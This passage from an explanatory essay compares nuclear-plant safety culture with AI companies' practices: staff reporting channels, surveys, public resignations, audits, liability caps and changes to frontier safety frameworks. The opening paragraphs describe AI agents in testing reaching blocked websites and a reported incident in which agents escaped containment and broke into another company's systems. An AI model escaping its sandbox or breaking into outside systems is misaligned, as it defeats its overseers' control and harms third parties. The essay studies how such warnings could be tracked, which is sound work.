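Suppose testers at an AI company find that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, has reached a website that its test environment should have blocked. They block that site and carry on. Three weeks later another agent reaches a different site, and they block that one too. Each repair works and neither incident does any harm. Staff at Davis-Besse handled the clogged filters in the same way. An assessor would learn more from a log showing the fourth or fifth such repair than from any interview about a questioning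 attitude.

Keeping such records need not take much work. Kroll and colleagues note that software is easier to trace than most engineered products, because programmers' tools automatically keep a complete history of changes. Companies keep much poorer records of why they changed their requirements or goals. They also already have incidents to learn from. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents in a test escaped their containment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An assessor would ask whether earlier tests had produced smaller escapes, who recorded them and what happened to those records.

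The risk culture scores in the last column also need care, because Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. NVIDIA got the highest mark, 75 per cent, for promising in its framework to embed "risk-aware practices" in daily work, interview engineering teams about warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50 per cent, largely for compulsory training in information security. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less. Stelling and colleagues also note that a company with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

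### Raising concerns at a plant and at an AI company

Of the safety culture traits, the environment for raising concerns has the most evidence in both the nuclear industry and AI companies. At a nuclear plant, an assessor can draw on a rule against retaliation, staff surveys, allegations to the regulator and, in bad cases, a public letter.

AI companies come closest to nuclear practice in their rules protecting staff who raise concerns. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and some companies have made further promises. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy. It promised to protect them from retaliation, to let complaints about that executive go to the board, and not to use non-disparagement agreements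 to stop people raising safety concerns in public. G42, an Emirati company, received the same score for anonymous reporting and a promise to deal with reports promptly. Microsoft and xAI scored 75 per cent. OpenAI scored 25 per cent, because its framework included a whistleblower policy but no commitment against retaliation. Most of the others scored 10 per cent or less.

Davis-Besse would have done well on this test in 2003 because it had the policies and courses, even though junior staff hardly spoke in front of senior managers. A written promise of protection is useful because employees can hold the company to it, but it is very weak evidence that they dare to rely on it.

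Surveys are the next step. None of the proposals includes results from one that asked an AI company's staff whether they felt free to speak. xAI's framework raises the possibility of surveying employees, but about their views on important future developments in AI. A useful survey could borrow the questions on reporting from Britain's nuclear inventory. It would have to give results by team, since the people who test models for dangerous abilities may be a small part of the company. In a team of eight, though, nobody can be sure their answers are anonymous, so an outside body would have to hold them.

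Allegations like those that Millstone's employees took to the NRC are harder to replace, and the nearest equivalent at AI companies is a public resignation. Barkett and colleagues name Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI, and propose putting departing employees' accounts on one timeline with changes to company policies and competitors' moves. If several people who left at different times independently describe the same change, their accounts support one another.

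But a count of resignations would be even more ambiguous than a count of allegations. People who resign publicly are those who can accept the consequences, so a company with no such resignations may have contented staff or staff with too much to lose. AI experts can also change jobs easily, and Kroll and colleagues note that they do leave companies that don't seem serious about safety. Many probably leave silently, so the company loses the people most likely to object and there is no record of why they left. When people who resign publicly do make allegations, no inspector with a right to see the company's files checks them.

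The NRC could write its letter to Holtec about Palisades because its inspectors had been inside the plant, and they can return to check whether the company's plan has worked. No agency routinely inspects AI companies in this way.

An assessor whom a company did let in could still reach a verdict. The evidence would have to include things that are hard to stage:

- the date, subject and outcome of every report through the anonymous channel in the past year, with names removed;
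- a release that the company delayed or changed because somebody below management objected, and the name of the person who made the decision;
- interviews with people whom the assessor chose, including some who have left;
- a seat at the meetings where managers decide whether a model is ready, to see who speaks and what happens when they disagree.

If the log of reports shows steady use and prompt answers, and two interviewees separately describe the same delayed release, the company has good evidence of a healthy environment. If a company with thousands of employees has had no reports at all, the assessor should suspect a problem with the reporting channel before crediting the managers. Written objections and written replies would make the assessment much easier, because the assessor could see whether managers had answered each objection or only acknowledged it.

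### What nuclear assessors could rely on

The NRC's questions carry weight because it can shut down a plant, which costs the owner far more than a fine. Under SB 53, a large developer in California must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks it, though Stelling and colleagues say the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The developer also writes the framework and can rewrite it, so a fine for breaking promises gives it a reason to promise less. A nuclear company cannot change the technical limits in its licence on its own.

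Insurers also put pressure on nuclear plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can obtain. Kierans and colleagues see this as a model for AI companies, which would accept federal certification of their safety practices in return for limited liability. This might persuade companies to sign up, but Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the cap limits what a company pays, not the harm it can do. It is unclear whether AI insurers will put similar pressure on companies. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, while one organisation has proposed a standard that would reward companies for passing audits.

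The NRC's resident inspectors can look around a plant on any day, but most outside evaluators of AI models see only what any customer sees. A few get early or deeper access, under confidential contracts that depend on the company's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues describe the results as snapshots, because companies often update their systems without inviting the evaluators back.

AI companies are also harder to compare because there are so few of them. The threshold that flags roughly two of the 15 organisations in Britain's nuclear benchmark would flag fewer than one of the five companies that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier. AI companies also offer fewer physical signs to inspect. A nuclear inspector can measure a leak or count scrams, but Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that a worrying anomaly in an AI model can't always be distinguished from its normal behaviour.

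Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. This is an argument for looking at culture, because a company's reporting habits and the way it settles arguments about release dates probably change much more slowly than its models. A finding about them could still be useful after the company has replaced the model that the auditors tested. The auditors would have to reach it faster than the NRC, which takes at least a year to turn repeated findings into a cross-cutting issue.

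An industry body like INPO is harder for AI companies to copy than it looks, because INPO depends on operators' shared fear of an accident and on ratings that their peers know. The Frontier Model Forum has analysed what AI companies' safety frameworks have in common, but did not score them. Its members also compete for the same customers and researchers, so a frank peer review of one company would give its rivals a list of its weaknesses. Kroll and colleagues think that nuclear power, aviation and some other industries changed when companies saw that their survival depended on safety, and that technology companies have recognised this unevenly at best.

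### Does the comparison hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, that experts disagree about the risks, and that nobody knows how fast it will develop. Most of these objections target proposals modelled on the control of nuclear weapons, such as treaties and export controls. They matter less for safety culture, because a testing team can be afraid of its director whether or not its product is digital. Kierans and colleagues similarly reply that the civil nuclear power industry is a better comparison than the bomb.

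Disagreement about the risks is the exception, because the IAEA's definition depends on knowing which issues are significant. At a nuclear plant, everyone agrees that the danger is a release of radioactive material. Hendrycks and colleagues and Kroll and colleagues both use Chernobyl, but Hendrycks's group is concerned with catastrophes that AI might cause. Kroll's group rejects the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and worries about harm from particular systems in use, such as a health-care model that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Assessors from the two groups could examine the same company and list different ignored warnings. Before judging a company's culture, assessors would have to agree with the company on which harms count and publish a list of those harms.

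Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where the two fields differ. It gives people words for a problem, shows them which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. On that view, AI policy can learn as much from the NRC's trouble enforcing a safety culture as from INPO's success in describing one, and anyone planning to score AI companies' cultures should first read about the NRC's experience.

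Kroll and colleagues have a different complaint, about culture rather than nuclear power. Under the heading "Culture is not an operating system", they draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install. A culture grows out of an organisation's history, its pay and promotions, and who has power over whom. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior person to overrule a senior one, but the decision stands only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to accept a short-term loss. Otherwise managers reopen the argument every time. Engineers objected to the Challenger launch, and their managers let them speak and then went ahead.

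The same group warns that borrowed practices can become rituals. A company can appoint an official critic, but in experiments with teams, a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the dissent was part of the procedure. Documents can also pile up unused.

This criticism is strongest against the vaguer proposals, especially scores for tone, and weaker against the structural ones. A company can't create trust by decree, but it can decide who may stop a release and whom that person reports to, and it can require a written answer to every objection. Kroll and colleagues do not reject such measures, but want them to carry real authority. Their example from the software industry is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep complex, constantly changing services running. It combines technical safeguards with a habit of measuring and managing risk, and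 it works partly because an outage costs the company money straight away. These companies can therefore develop such habits, but they may lack the incentive when a safety measure would delay a profitable product.

Nuclear indicators are also practical to borrow now, because asking who can stop a release doesn't require better methods for measuring AI risk. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing promise on every criterion. It would score 75 per cent on governance, which includes culture, against a median of 20, but only 39 per cent on risk analysis, against a median of 17. One reading is that methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet, whereas methods for running a careful organisation do, and most companies have not adopted them.

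Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not show AI companies drifting towards an accident. Resignations and rewritten policies are consistent with drift, but also with learning. People in AI are also more aware of these dangers than NASA or the NRC were at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing drift from learning by what prompts policy changes. A company that is learning would change its policies when it discovers something about safety, whereas one that is drifting would loosen them in response to a competitor's move.

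Nobody has yet run that test across the industry, but some of the material for it is public. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's third framework, unlike its second, allowed the company to justify a release by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models. Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally pause development, and published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues accept that some changes may reflect learning or may affect only what a company discloses, but outsiders can't tell whether that is the case if the company doesn't publish its reasons.

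The nuclear record gives particular reason to watch for AI companies judging their risk by comparison with competitors. If they all do this, a weakness they share will look normal, as acid on the reactor head came to look normal at Davis-Besse. An assessor could start without anyone's permission by listing the date of each change to a company's safety framework, whether it tightened or loosened a commitment, and whether a safety finding or a rival's release came just before it.
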